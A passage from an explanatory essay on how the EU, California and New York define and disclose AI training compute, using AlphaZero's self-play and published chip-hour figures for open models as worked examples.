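- training separate models that only score or evaluate the main one's work.

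California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that the count includes integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

New York's final definition is almost identical. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, and had a separate test for models trained on a larger model's outputs. The amended law dropped both, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the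 amendment on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Dropping the cost test probably makes the law easier to apply, since AlphaZero's self-play alone could have cost from $73,000 to $292,500, depending on the rental terms.

None of these laws would cover AlphaZero, which can only play a board game. The table below illustrates what each definition would include if it applied to the chess run.

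| Definition | Would self-play count? | Total for AlphaZero | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, model without systemic risk | Probably not, because it doesn't directly update the network | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 10²³, a guide to which models are general-purpose |
| EU, test for systemic risk | Yes, because DeepMind kept the training games private | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 10²⁵ |
| The same test, if DeepMind had published the games | Could be left out | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ |
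| California and New York | Probably, as part of the original training run | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 10²⁶ |

The third row is odd because publishing the games would have cut AlphaZero's total by a factor of about 375 without changing the program or the work that went into it. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who collects text from the internet, but much less for the company that generated the data.

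AlphaZero's repeated runs and its matches against Stockfish would probably not count towards training compute under the EU rules. The tuning it inherited from AlphaGo Zero is harder to classify, because the exemption covers research that helps only through lessons people learned, and an automatic optimiser chose many of the inherited settings.

The EU guidelines let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, and they count all number formats equally. For estimates based on hardware, the Commission's examples assume 50 per cent utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's typical range. At 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 40 per cent lower, which is more than the permitted error.

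When a training run generates its own data, as AlphaZero's did through self-play, developers should count the operations for generation and learning separately and add them. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of forward passes, in which a network evaluates an input, by the operations in a full pass, which also includes the learning step. Self-play uses forward passes without the learning step, so applying the formula to all of AlphaZero's evaluations would give 2.9 × 10²² operations, about three times too many and nearly twice what the TPUs could have done at peak speed.

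### What developers disclose

None of these laws makes developers publish their training compute. California's required transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, risk assessments. New York has similar requirements, and large developers must also file a statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts. In the EU, developers must document their computing resources, but they give this information to the EU's AI Office only on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of open-source models may be exempt even from that, unless the model poses systemic risk.

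Public disclosure is therefore largely voluntary, and it is most detailed for models that anyone can download. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists several:

| Model | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters (OpenAI) | H100, number not listed | 2.1 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 4,096 H200s | about 6 million |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 1,024 H100s | about 1.4 million |
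| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 512 H800s | about 258,000 |

The MiniMax entry is useful because it separates reinforcement learning from the rest of the training, but even these figures need checking. The *Olmo 3* report criticises reducing training to a single dollar figure, and instead gives the number of chips and the wall-clock time, about 56 days. Multiplying 56 days by 1,024 chips gives exactly the total that *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists for Olmo 3.1, alongside a cost of about $2.75 million. The total therefore appears to count every chip as busy for all 56 days, which also included evaluations.

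Wall-clock time works well here because the number of chips comes with it, unlike in many retellings of AlphaZero's four hours.

Much less is public about leading closed models. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. When such reports are missing, it can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns against using these inferred estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the argument would be circular. A lack of disclosure therefore makes it harder to study that effect, which is one of the main uses of compute records.

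### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have commercial reasons to keep training compute secret. A competitor who knows how much compute went into a model, and how well the model performs, can estimate how efficient its developer's methods are. A breakdown of the compute used to generate training data and the compute used to learn from it would reveal even more about those methods. California and New York let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish.

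This is a good reason to keep some details private, but a weaker one for withholding the total. DeepSeek and OpenAI have published GPU-hours for models that compete with others. Developers could also delay the details, as DeepSeek did for about eight months with R1, or give them to a regulator in confidence. Confidential reports help enforce a threshold, but they don't let outside researchers compare runs or check the regulator's work. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, which must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

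Voluntary reporting also skews the available figures. DeepSeek presented V3's low cost as one of its strengths, but a company with a very inefficient run has little reason to publish its figures. The published figures may therefore make training look cheaper than it usually is.

Measuring compute takes work, especially for synthetic data. Different teams may generate the data over many months, and only part of it may end up in the final training set. Some in the industry have therefore asked the EU not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The rule on discarded data partly answers this objection, because a developer doesn't need to trace which samples it kept. But it does need to know which model the data was for, and the guidelines give no method for dividing the compute when several models use the same data.

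Recording chip-hours is easier than measuring utilisation precisely. *DeepLoop* took its running times from logs that its software had kept anyway, and a large company presumably keeps at least as good a record of such expensive equipment. Even a rough value for utilisation, with a stated margin of error, would be more useful than none.

The most serious objection is that compute is a weak guide to ability. KataGo overtook a close copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the compute, and a model can also improve by searching or reasoning for longer when someone uses it. A regulator who looked only at training compute could miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The EU partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and by letting the developer of a model above it argue that the model doesn't.

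But this objection applies to comparing runs by compute alone, so the list also includes strength and search effort. Wu could measure KataGo's fifty-fold reduction in compute only because Facebook's researchers had published ELF OpenGo's hardware, running time and network, along with a program to play against. The same comparison is impossible in chess because AlphaZero has not been released.
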